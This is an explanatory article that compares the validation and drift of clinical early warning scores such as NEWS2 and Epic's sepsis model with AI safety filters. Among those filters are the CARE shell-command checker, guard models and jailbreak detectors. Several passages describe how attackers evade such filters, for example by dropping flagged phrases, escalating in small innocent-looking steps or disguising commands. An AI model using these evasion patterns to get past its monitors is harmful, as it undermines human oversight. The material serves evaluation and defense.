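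A test is also too easy if information about the test cases was used to build the score. This is called leakage, and near-duplicates are a common cause. Suppose a program generates 1,000 attacks from 50 templates, 20 from each, and the developers randomly assign 70% to building the score and 30% to testing it. For any given test attack, the chance that the other 19 from its template were all assigned to testing too is $0.3^{19}$, or about one in nine billion. The test therefore measures how well the score recognizes templates that were used to build it. Keeping each template entirely on one side of the split solves this. Hospital researchers have to do the same with patients, since one person's readings at noon and at four o'clock are often nearly identical.

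Leakage can also come from signals that appear only after someone suspects the problem. If a score for predicting an infection uses antibiotic orders as a signal, it will do very well on past records, because doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection. On the ward, it will mostly alert doctors to patients they are already treating. An AI filter would have the same flaw if one of its signals were a user complaint or an account suspension that came after the misuse.

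### How many true events a test needs

A test with a million harmless sessions and 20 attacks gives a precise estimate of the false-positive rate but a very rough estimate of sensitivity. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity when a score catches 80% of the true events in a test.

| True events in the test | Caught | 95% confidence interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 28 | 64% to 90% |
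| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% |

Gerry and colleagues cite guidance that an external validation needs at least 100 patients with the outcome, and preferably more than 200. The outcomes in early warning studies typically occur in 1% to 2% of patients, so 100 events require 5,000 to 10,000 patients. If one agent session in 1,000 involved misbehavior, a developer would need about 100,000 sessions with known outcomes.

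These intervals assume that the cases are independent. A thousand attacks from 50 templates can contain little more information than 50 attacks, because a score that misses one attack from a template will probably miss the other 19. The NEXUS agent checker's 128 test plans came from nine templates, so they provided less information than 128 independent plans would have.

### What an audit of 95 studies found

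Gerry and colleagues reviewed 95 studies, published between 2001 and 2019, that developed or externally validated early warning scores. Eight scores had no external validation. Most of the testing was of two scores, MEWS (43 studies) and NEWS (40 studies).

Twenty-three of the studies developed a new score and reported an external validation, but only five tested the new score on outside data. The other 18 tested an older score on the data they had used to build the new one. Comparing the two scores on that data favors the new one because it was fitted to those patients.

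Many of the tests were also small. Half had 126 or fewer patients with the outcome, and a quarter had fewer than 35. Of the 63 external validations that mentioned missing data, 36 dropped the incomplete records. This can distort the results, since staff may take different measurements depending on how sick a patient is.

Researchers assessed calibration in only about 15% of the external validations (13 of 84 according to the review's abstract, though its main text counts 15). Most of those assessments used the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, and only four studies showed a calibration plot. Calibration was rarely assessed partly because scores such as NEWS give only a total, with no stated risk to check.

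The reviewers used a checklist called PROBAST and rated every study at high risk of bias. One weak area was enough for that rating, and the statistical analysis was weak in all but two of the studies. The rating is a reason to distrust small differences between scores, but it doesn't mean the scores fail to identify sick patients. NEWS has since ranked patients fairly well in large studies with better methods.

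### The defense of NEWS

Gerry and colleagues warned in their review that early warning scores might perform worse than reported and harm patient care. In a published reply, a group of practicing clinicians called this alarmist and said the review contained no evidence of harm. They were right about the evidence, because the review examined how researchers had tested the scores, not what happened to patients. Scott and colleagues reviewed patient outcomes in 2026 and found no sign that using NEWS or NEWS2 worsened them, though the certainty of the evidence was low.

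The clinicians also wrote that staff use NEWS alongside their own judgment, and that concern about a patient is reason enough to call for help, whatever the total score. This is a good answer to the worry about missed patients, but it helps less with false alarms because staff still have to respond to them.

Their claim that NEWS is "by far the most validated system in clinical use" is weaker. By the review's count, slightly more studies had tested MEWS. A large number of tests is also weak evidence for a score if most of them share the same faults, which was the reviewers' main complaint. The clinicians also cite the original evaluation, but it used the designers' own database, so the later tests in Denmark, South Korea, the United States and elsewhere are better evidence.

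Wright and Morgan, who helped develop the 1997 score from which the others derive, also replied. They objected that their score was meant to help inexperienced staff get an expert to the bedside of a patient with abnormal vital signs, not to predict anything. Too much happens to a patient afterward, they argued, for a few bedside measurements to predict the outcome.

This is a fair objection to tests that use death within 30 days as the outcome. But a threshold still separates patients who get a visit from those who may not, and researchers can test whether the right patients get one. Goodacre and colleagues tested this by comparing NEWS2 scores with experts' judgments about who needed urgent treatment.

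### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known external test failure in this field involves a fitted model, not a point score. In 2018 Epic, the American patient-record company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The first version of the model was a logistic regression, and hundreds of hospitals used it.

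In 2021, a team at Michigan Medicine published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At those rates, about 180 patients in every 1,000 stays would have an alert, 22 of them with sepsis, and another 44 would have sepsis but no alert.

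The two sides had measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab tests. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one American health agencies use, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its model predicted the sepsis clinicians had recognized, at the time they recognized it. A patient whose sepsis everyone overlooked might not count as a case in Epic's data, although an alert would be most useful for that patient.

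The model also used antibiotics as a signal, which is the leakage problem described above. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the likely reasons for the model's poor results. The choice of definition may therefore explain part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures, but a hospital buying an early warning system needs the figure for patients whose treatment has not started.

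According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the AUROC in external tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, so Michigan wasn't simply an unlucky site. A hospital couldn't have known in advance where in that range its own result would fall.

### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that addressed many of the criticisms. It uses gradient-boosted trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, at four American health systems. For each system, they found the cutoff score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

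| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% | Positive predictive value at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the results supported the vendor's claims. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and the first version reached only 0.65 to 0.84 on the same encounters. The result is more convincing because Singh and Andrew Wong, who both worked on the critical 2021 study, were also on this team.

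If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of cases, perhaps far fewer, even though the model ranks patients well in both places. All four systems had retrained the model on their own records, so each test used later patients from the same sites. These tests can't show how the model would do at a hospital that installed it without retraining.

The sensitivity of 60% also leaves out patients who already met the definition of sepsis by the end of the first hour. Wong and colleagues excluded them because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour if the patient has no blood count yet. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, as they would for a hospital, the sensitivity there falls from 60% to 42%.

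In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. Clinicians couldn't see the scores, so the alerts couldn't change the outcomes. The AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 under three standard definitions of sepsis. The highest figure came from the definition used in American hospital quality reports, although the hospitals had trained the model on a different one.

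The mix of patients mattered even more. With the definition used in training, the AUROC was 0.89 over all encounters but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, hardly any of whom had sepsis. These people are easy to rank below the sick patients, which raises the overall AUROC. Testing an AI filter on thousands of trivial chats will raise its AUROC in the same way.

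### CARE, a weighted score for commands

Among AI filters, CARE has one of the more careful published tests. Liu and colleagues designed it to check each shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, before an agent runs it. The score has four parts, each between 0 and 1:

- what the command does, such as reading a file or deleting a disk (weight 0.3)
- which files or folders it touches, with writing usually scored higher than reading (0.3)
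- whether it matches any of 139 rules for dangerous patterns (0.3)
- whether its structure is risky, for example because it passes text to another program to run (0.1)

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores at least 0.35. In between, a few signs of danger are strong enough for an immediate block, and a language model decides the other cases. In one example, an agent copies a newly built website to another server. The command gets 0.40 for what it does and 0.75 for matching a rule about transfers between machines, and zero for the other two parts. The total is

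$$0.3 \times 0.40 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.345,$$

which is just below the level for a block. The language model then allows it, correctly.

Liu and colleagues collected 1,862 commands and used 1,313 of them to tune the weights and thresholds. The other 549, of which 220 were dangerous, formed the main test set. They kept all commands from the same template on the same side of the split, which prevents the most obvious leakage.

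The rules and the test probably still overlap somewhat. Of the 139 pattern rules, 92 come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack methods, and 137 of the dangerous test commands come from a library organized around the same catalog, so the people who wrote the rules could have learned what the test would contain without seeing any of the test commands. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that overlap is possible, and also tested CARE on three collections that don't draw on this catalog.

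### How much the weights matter

On the main test, Liu and colleagues also varied the weights while keeping the threshold at 0.15. For this they used a version of CARE that has no language model and blocks everything scoring at or above the threshold.

| Weights (action, location, patterns, structure) | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 (chosen) | 75.9% | 1.8% | 85.0% |
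| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 76.4% | 1.8% | 85.3% |
| 0.25 each | 76.8% | 2.7% | 84.9% |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 96.8% | 23.1% | 83.7% |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 73.2% | 1.8% | 83.2% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0 | 55.9% | 1.8% | 70.5% |

The weights with the best F1 in the table beat the chosen weights by one command, catching 168 instead of 167. Equal weights do almost exactly as well as tuned ones, as Dawes would have expected.

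Raising the action's weight from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers F1 by only 1.3 points, but the filter then blocks 76 of the 329 harmless commands instead of 6. Lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 with the original weights gives exactly the same sensitivity and false-positive rate. This is probably because CARE gives any command it doesn't recognize an action score of 0.35. With a weight of 0.3, that score adds 0.105 to the total, which is below 0.15 but above 0.10. With a weight of 0.6, it adds 0.21. Both changes therefore block unrecognized commands even when nothing else about them is suspicious. Changing one weight can have the same effect as changing the threshold, and a developer who reports only F1 may not notice.

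### CARE on outside data

The next table compares the full version of CARE with a plain 22-rule keyword filter. The sensitivities on the three outside sets are calculated from the published F1 scores and false-positive rates.

| Test set | Dangerous commands | CARE, sensitivity | CARE, false-positive rate | CARE, F1 | Keyword filter, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 220 | 75.9% | 0.9% | 85.6% | 29.5% |
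| Published exploits | 123 | 53.7% | 8.1% | 66.3% | 81.5% |
| Misuse of ordinary programs | 69 | 59.4% | 13.0% | 68.9% | 51.6% |
| Disguised commands | 250 | 88.8% | 11.6% | 88.6% | 56.2% |

CARE kept its sensitivity on disguised commands, which it decodes in a special step, but its sensitivity fell considerably on the other two sets. Those two sets are small. With 69 dangerous commands, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity of 59.4% runs from about 48% to 70%.

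The keyword filter ranked last among the real filters in the main test but first on the published exploits. Liu and colleagues explain that exploit code contains stock destructive commands that keywords match easily. The keyword filter caught only 17% of the dangerous commands in the main test, so someone who had tested the two filters only on published exploits would have chosen the wrong one.

The rise in false positives matters more for everyday use. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of commands were dangerous, CARE would stop about 76 dangerous commands in every 10,000 and wrongly block about 90 harmless ones. With the rates from the published exploits, it would stop about 54 and wrongly block about 805, so its positive predictive value would fall from 46% to 6%.

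The harmless commands in the outside tests came from the same public collection as most of those in the main test. However, nearly a third of the pool consisted of commands that only look dangerous, which Liu and colleagues had included deliberately. The false-positive rate for ordinary work is therefore probably lower than 8%, though it could be close to that for an agent that often cleans up temporary files or changes permissions.

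An outside test can also change which of two versions of a filter performs better. In the main test of CARE, adding the language model halved the false-positive rate without reducing sensitivity, but the difference was only three harmless commands. Liu and colleagues then had a language model write 600 commands from prompts with harmful intent and ran them in an isolated system. Without a filter, 449 succeeded, compared with 224 under the version of CARE that doesn't use a language model and 315 under the full version. The language model had let through 91 attacks that the score alone would have stopped, a weakness that didn't show up in the main test. The same language model had also written the attacks, which may have made it less likely to flag them.

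### When none of the signals is present

Corll's proxy filter caught none of the attacks in two outside datasets. One, SafeMTData, contains conversations that move toward a harmful request in small, innocent-looking steps. The other, Anthropic's hh-rlhf, supplied examples of social engineering, or manipulation.

No change to the formula could have helped, because when every signal is absent, each $x_i$ is 0 and so is the total, whatever the weights are. The older weighted average also caught nothing. A developer can fix bad weights by recalculating them, but has to find a new way to analyze the conversation if a signal is missing.

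Leaving these datasets out of the headline results is reasonable for a paper about how to combine signals. For someone deciding whether to install the filter, the sensitivity of 90.8% needs a correction. If a share *q* of real attacks avoids suspicious phrases altogether, the overall sensitivity is

$$0.908 \times (1-q),$$

or about 45% if half of them do.

Medical scores have similar limits. NEWS excludes children and pregnant women, which causes little trouble because a nurse can see who is a child. The operator of a proxy can't tell beforehand which attackers will use the phrases on its list, and so can't check the others another way. Attackers who know about the list also have a reason to avoid its phrases.

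### Why ranking travels better than risk

When a score is applied to new data, its ranking of cases often holds up better than its predicted risks. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a model for family doctors and a simplified version of it. At a Dutch teaching hospital, where 163 of 440 patients had sepsis, the simplified version ranked patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80, but 1.4 times as many patients had sepsis as it predicted. Ranking can also get worse, as it did at a second Dutch hospital, where the AUROC was 0.70.

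Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, found the same pattern in AI filters. Privacy rules often prevent a provider from reading its customers' messages, so it can't check whether its guard model is judging them correctly. The researchers trained separate models to estimate the chance that a guard model's verdict on a text is right. They used 13 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary text, and in each round they trained on 12 and tested on the other one. This is a much harder test than a random split, because the held-out dataset can contain a kind of attack absent from the training data.

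The guard models were right only 58% to 69% of the time, averaged over the datasets. Among the models that state a probability that a verdict is correct, the best had an AUROC of 0.78 for telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The guard model was right about 37 percentage points more often in the fifth of cases where this model was most confident than in the fifth where it was least confident. None of the models that state a probability was well calibrated. The lowest expected calibration error was 0.206, which means that even the best-calibrated model's stated probabilities were off by about 20 percentage points on average.

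Base rates probably explain much of the difference. One of the guard models, Granite Guardian, wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless texts and missed about 59% of harmful ones. It would therefore be right about 90% of the time on a dataset of ordinary text, but only about 41% of the time on a dataset made up entirely of attacks. A model trained on a mixture of the two has no way to adjust for which kind of dataset comes next, so its risk estimates will be too high on one and too low on the other, even if it ranks the cases within each dataset correctly. A provider that knew the new base rate could correct for it, but the privacy rules that make the method necessary also make the base rate hard to measure.

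Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the estimates to rank verdicts, so that a provider accepts the most trustworthy ones and sends the rest to a stronger automated check. With the best ranking for each guard model, a provider could accept between 24% and 36% of verdicts with an error rate of at most 10%. The researchers found the cutoffs for accepting verdicts using the correct labels for the held-out datasets. A provider that can't read any of its traffic has no such labels, so it could rank its verdicts usefully but wouldn't know which cutoff keeps the error rate that low.

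## How a fixed score goes out of date

A good result in an outside test shows that a score worked in one place during one period. Afterward the points usually stay the same for years, while the patients, the software and the attackers change. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that every prediction model has an expiration date, though usually an unstated one. A fixed score becomes less accurate as the cases, the signals or their link to the outcome change, a problem known as drift.

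### Four causes of drift

The risk at a given total depends on how common the outcome is and on how much more often each signal appears in true events than in harmless cases. Each cause in the table changes at least one of these.

| Cause | Hospital example | AI filter example |
|---|---|---|
| A new mix of cases | The patients on a ward get older | A company starts selling its coding agent to accountants |
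| A changed signal | A monitor replaces the nurse's count of breaths | A new version of a toxicity model gives the same text a lower score |
| A changed response to alerts | A new emergency team saves more of the patients who score 7 | A filter that used to warn starts to block |
| People adapting to the score | A worried nurse writes down 21 breaths instead of 20 | Attackers stop using the phrases on the filter's list |

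Accountants may send files to outside addresses all day, so the invented agent score would add its 2 points for this mostly to honest work.

Even a better way of measuring a signal can make a fixed score less accurate. Suppose busy nurses used to write down a normal breathing rate for nearly everyone, so that a recorded rate of 22 meant someone had noticed a patient struggling. A monitor that counts correctly will record 22 for many patients who are fine, so the 2 points for that rate will be weaker evidence that a patient is struggling. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites research in which new ways of measuring a signal disrupted calibration in nine real examples.

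When staff respond better to patients with high totals, fewer of them die, and the score seems to overstate their risk. A hospital that raised its threshold because of the lower death rate could lose the improvement. In an AI filter, the filter's response can also change the signals it scores. The invented agent score gives a point for retrying an action after a refusal. If the filter starts to block actions that it used to allow with a warning, honest agents will get more refusals, retry more often and collect more points.

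A nurse who records 21 breaths a minute when the true rate is slightly lower adds 2 points to the patient's score and perhaps prompts a visit from a doctor. This makes the record less accurate but may well help the patient. People attacking an AI safety filter, by contrast, adapt in order to make its score fail.

### Stated risks usually drift before ranking

EuroSCORE, which predicts death in the hospital after heart surgery, is a clear case of long-run drift. It exists both as a point score and as a logistic regression. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of the regression version that covered 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6% and the death rate had fallen to 2.8%, so the prediction had gone from 1.4 times the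 actual death rate to 2.7 times.

The prediction rose, as it should have, because the patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. But surgery, anesthesia and aftercare had improved, and the model's fixed coefficients still reflected earlier results. A surgeon with average results would therefore have appeared to lose far fewer patients than expected. The AUROC, meanwhile, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

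Models for predicting kidney injury in US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals followed the same pattern. Researchers built them on patients from 2003 and tested them on later patients up to 2012. The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but the models increasingly overstated the risk as the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. This happened with every method, including logistic regression and neural networks, so using a more elaborate model does not prevent the problem. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* tracked a model of severe tooth loss, unchanged since 2016, through 2024. Its AUROC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, but the number of cases fell from 101% of the number predicted to 79%.

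*Validation is not enough*, a study of several clinical AI systems after deployment, found that calibration worsened earlier and more than discrimination did. A team that monitored only the AUROC, which measures discrimination, would have missed most of the decline.

Sometimes a change in the base rate accounts for most of the drift. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a VA model that estimates the chance of hospitalization or death within 90 days. They applied its original coefficients to 27.8 million yearly records for 7.2 million veterans. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the positive predictive value fell from 18.3% for the scores of December 2016 to 14.3% for those of December 2020. Over the same years, the share of all veterans who died or were hospitalized fell from 3.8% to 3.0%.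 If the sensitivity and false-positive rate had stayed the same, that decline alone would have lowered the positive predictive value to about 14.9%.

Kolla and colleagues associate the drift mainly with the COVID-19 pandemic. But about two-thirds of the fall had already appeared in the scores from December 2019, whose 90-day follow-up ended in March 2020, so the pandemic is unlikely to explain all of it. The first two years showed no significant drift, which suggests that a score can be stable for a while and then change quickly.

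There is little direct evidence that early warning scores go out of date. *Logistic early warning scores to predict death* tested NEWS on patients recovering from heart surgery. The AUROC was 0.754 on randomly chosen readings, 0.717 on readings from after 2016, and 0.833 on the last tenth of each patient's readings. The lower figure for readings after 2016 is weak evidence that NEWS was getting worse. It could reflect drift, since nobody had fitted NEWS to any of these readings, but the AUROC varied more with how the researchers chose the readings than with the date.

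### NEWS2 in COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic gave hospitals a new mix of patients within weeks. UK hospitals were already using NEWS2 and kept using it for patients with COVID-19, though little was known about how well it would work. *Evaluation and improvement of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS2) for COVID-19* (Carr, Bendayan and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 1,276 patients admitted to two London hospitals in March and April 2020, and then on 6,237 patients from five other UK hospital trusts, a hospital in Oslo and two hospitals in Wuhan. The test used a model that predicted death or transfer to intensive care within 14 days of admission from the NEWS2 total at admission and the patient's age. The model included age because doctors would consider it anyway.

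| Patients | Had the outcome within 14 days | AUROC, NEWS2 and age |
|---|---|---|
| London, where the researchers fitted the model | 31% | 0.700 |
| Five other UK trusts | 30% to 42% | 0.623 to 0.729 |
| Oslo | 24% | 0.786 |
| Wuhan | 4% | 0.815 |

Carr and colleagues call the British results poor to moderate. The median NEWS2 score at admission to the two London hospitals was 2, for which the chart requires only a nurse's assessment. But nearly a third of the patients died or went to intensive care within two weeks.

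Much of the weakness comes from the 14-day horizon. Staff use NEWS2 to find patients who need help within hours, and for outcomes within three days, its AUROC in London was 0.764. *Early Warning Scores in Patients with Suspected COVID-19 Infection in Emergency Departments* reported an AUROC of 0.825 for death within 48 hours in 663 patients. It was 0.804 in those who tested positive for the virus and 0.863 in those who tested negative, but with only 53 deaths in all, the difference could easily be due to chance. The new disease may have made NEWS2 somewhat worse at predicting short-term deterioration, but these studies don't show a severe decline.

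The use of extra oxygen, one of the signals in NEWS2, appears to have meant less than before. NEWS2 adds 2 points for extra oxygen however much the patient needs, so a patient with failing lungs can need more and more without gaining points for it. When Carr and colleagues used a regression to select from a long list of additional measurements, oxygen flow rate had the largest effect after the NEWS2 total. In the three-day model, it was the only addition the regression kept.

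The full extended 14-day model added eight measurements, including age, oxygen flow and several blood tests. It raised the AUROC in London from 0.700 to 0.735 and improved ranking at the other sites too, but the risks it predicted were wrong at most of those sites, usually too low. The three-day model was calibrated even worse, and adding oxygen flow worsened its ranking at one London trust. Differences in the records probably contributed to these problems. Southampton had the flow rate for 260 of its 633 patients and Wuhan had it for none, so the researchers had to fill in the missing values.

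Scores designed for COVID-19 did not clearly solve the problem either. *External Validation of COVID-19 Risk Scores during Three Waves of Pandemic* compared two of them with NEWS in a group of German patients and found no significant advantage. One of the two, COVID-GRAM, had an AUROC of 0.88 for a combined outcome of intensive care, ventilation and death on the data used to build it. In the German patients, its AUROC was 0.75 for intensive care and 0.65 for death.

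### When another model supplies the signal

A hospital can tell when it starts treating a new disease or using a new monitor, but the developer of an AI filter may not know when the filter's inputs change. Many filters add up the outputs of models that another company runs and can change without notice.

The best-measured case is Perspective API, a free Google service that has scored text for toxicity from 0 to 1 since 2017. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used the service in February 2023 to rescore a public collection of about 99,000 prompts that it had scored by September 2020. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. A filter that added 2 points for any score above 0.5 would therefore have added them for 46% fewer prompts, with no change to its own code.

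The update lowered some scores and raised others, and 232 prompts moved from below 0.5 to above it. It also changed the toxicity rankings of AI models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 language models on a public benchmark that was only about six months old, 24 models changed rank, and one rose from 35th place to 23rd.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google retrained the Perspective model without a public log of changes and didn't let users stay on an old version. Google had good reasons to retrain it, because slurs and coded language change. But a developer who had tuned a threshold on the old scores had no way to keep using those scores.

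OpenAI warns users in the current documentation for its moderation service that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so policies that rely on the category scores "may need recalibration over time."

So far, however, the opposite problem may be more serious. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) describes a model from September 2024 and says that the published tests don't cover newer datasets or models. A filter that relied on the model in June 2026 had a stable signal, but OpenAI had tested that signal on text from nearly two years earlier.

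A change in the chatbot can also shift the signal, even if the moderation model stays the same. OpenAI notes that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. If a new chatbot explained its refusals at greater length, its replies could therefore get higher moderation scores even though it behaved more safely.

### Attackers study the score

The largest difference between the two fields is that some users deliberately try to evade AI safety filters, whereas patients don't try to hide their deterioration from NEWS2. This affects both how fast a score drifts out of date and what kind of damage the drift does.

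A suspicious phrase might appear in 40% of attacks and 0.4% of harmless conversations. Its likelihood ratio is then 100, which justifies giving it a lot of points. If attackers learn that the phrase gets them blocked, they might use it in only 2% of attacks, which lowers the likelihood ratio to 5. If that share falls to 0.2%, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, and the phrase is now evidence that a conversation is harmless. The people who still use it are mostly researchers, journalists and curious users, but the filter still adds the original points to their conversations.

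In EuroSCORE and the kidney models, the signals still separated high-risk patients from low-risk ones, so updating the risk assigned to each score would have corrected much of the error. When attackers stop showing a signal that a safety filter looks for, the score becomes worse at ranking cases by risk, and changing the risk assigned to each score can't fix that.

Attacks change even when nobody is targeting a particular filter. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of the jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

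Many of the jailbreaks came from a public website where users voted for the ones that worked, and the researchers sampled the popular ones more often. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or weren't trying to evade it. The result therefore measures the effect of changes in which jailbreaks were popular. The decline would probably be faster if people were deliberately testing the detector. But the attacks and chatbots date from 2023, so the exact rate is a poor guide to how a filter would perform today. There seems to be no comparable long record for a point-score filter.

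Piet and colleagues found that frequent retraining worked well on the same data. Each week, the detector labeled the new requests itself, and the researchers retrained it on those labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of jailbreaks missed from 4% to 0.3%, with no human labels after the first month. The method worked because most new jailbreaks resembled older ones. If the detector misses an entirely new kind of attack, it labels the examples as harmless, and retraining on those labels reinforces the error.

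They therefore added a separate check based on what a suspicious prompt does to a chatbot rather than on its wording. This check missed more attacks overall than the retrained detector (4.1%, at a false-positive rate of 1%), but it caught some new kinds that the detector had missed. A developer of a point score could similarly combine fast signals for familiar attacks with a slower, independent check to discover which signals are missing.

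### What to monitor

The quickest check is to count how often each signal appears, which needs no labels and can run every day. If retries after a refusal rise from 4% of sessions to 9% in the week the agent gets a new model, the developers should find out why before they trust the totals.

The people who maintain a score should also count missing inputs. A point score usually treats a signal it can't observe as absent, so a logging failure can look the same as a period with no risky activity. In *Validation is not enough*, missing and late inputs were more closely linked to worsening calibration than changes in the patients were, and they often appeared first.

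A developer can detect an upstream change by regularly scoring a fixed set of test cases. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend this for benchmarks that rely on a service like Perspective API. The cases don't change, so a different total must come from a change in the filter or in a model it uses. However, a fixed set can't reveal new attacks. For those, *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a detector that compares incoming attacks with known kinds and signals when the mix has changed enough to justify recalibration. The detector doesn't require data on whether any of the attacks succeeded.

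The alert rate is easy to track, and a sudden rise can reveal a problem. Early in the pandemic, for example, a widely used sepsis model raised more alerts, and Kolla and colleagues say this probably disrupted care. But a steady alert rate doesn't by itself show that a score still works. The VA model flagged the top tenth of veterans every year by design, so its alert rate stayed the same while its positive predictive value fell. An AI filter's alert rate can also stay level if the filter catches fewer attacks but flags more harmless sessions.

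Only outcomes can show whether the stated risks are still right. The usual check is to add them up and compare the sum with the number of events that occurred. For a filter that blocks actions, the events to count are attempts.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a system that automated this check for COVID-19 patients. After every 500 new patients, the system measured miscalibration in the latest 2,000 and updated the model if it passed a set limit. All three kinds of model in the study performed better with these updates than without them.

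A window of 2,000 sessions would be too small for most AI filters. In the invented agent example, 0.82% of sessions involved misbehavior, so 2,000 sessions would contain about 16 cases, and chance alone could easily produce anywhere from 8 to 24. In 10,000 sessions, the team would expect 82 cases, with a range of about 64 to 100. Even then, they would notice a 25% change in the number of cases but could easily miss a 10% change.

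### From a new intercept to a new score

When outcomes no longer match the stated risks, it makes sense to try the smallest repair first. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a review of tools for kidney disease, recommends adjusting the intercept and slope first, with partial or full retraining only if necessary.

| Repair | What changes | When it is enough |
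|---|---|---|
| New intercept | All the stated risks move in the same direction | Events have become more or less common at every total |
| New slope | The gap between the risks at low and high totals | High totals still mean more risk, but by a different amount |
| New weights | The points for each signal | Some signals have become stronger or weaker than others |
| New score | The signals, the outcome or the method | The existing signals no longer find the events that matter |

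Suppose the invented agent score now uses the refitted curve, with log odds of −5.79 + 0.81 × total. The agent then gets a new model. Reviewers read another 10,000 random sessions, with the same number of sessions at each total score as before. The curve predicts 82 cases of misbehavior, but the reviewers find 123.

A good first guess for the adjustment is the logarithm of observed over expected events:

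$$\log\frac{123}{82} = 0.41.$$

Adding 0.41 to every log odds raises the expected number to about 121. It falls slightly short because multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises a high risk by less than half. An adjustment of 0.43 gives 123, so the new curve is

$$\log(\text{odds}) = -5.36 + 0.81 \times \text{total}.$$

The points and the ranking stay the same, but the risk at a total of 4 rises from 7.2% to 10.7%, and the risk at a total of 3 rises to 5.1%. If catching one case is still worth 19 false alarms, the threshold risk is 5%, so the filter should now start flagging at a total of 3. That would raise the number of alerts from 200 to 600 and catch about 20 more cases.

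The team might reasonably wait for more data before making a change that takes so much work. The count of 123 has a 95% confidence interval of about 102 to 147, and at the lower end, a total of 3 means a risk of only 4.2%. The team should also check the totals of the 41 extra cases, because the adjustment assumes that these cases are spread across all the totals. If 30 of them had a total of zero, the new agent would be misbehaving in a way that none of the signals detects, and a new intercept would hide the problem.

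A score like NEWS2 gives no predicted risk to adjust, so the equivalent fix is to move the threshold, which is difficult under a single national standard. A hospital can still estimate the risk that a total of 5 represents for its own patients and plan staffing accordingly.

New weights need far more data than a new intercept, because the team has to estimate a number for every signal. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* explains that refitting a whole model is usually not the first choice in medicine. The new data are often scarce, so the model may fit chance patterns in them, and discarding the old data wastes information that is still useful. Attackers can force the team to decide earlier. If attackers have abandoned a phrase, its points are already wrong, and the filter stays weak while the team waits for hundreds of new cases.

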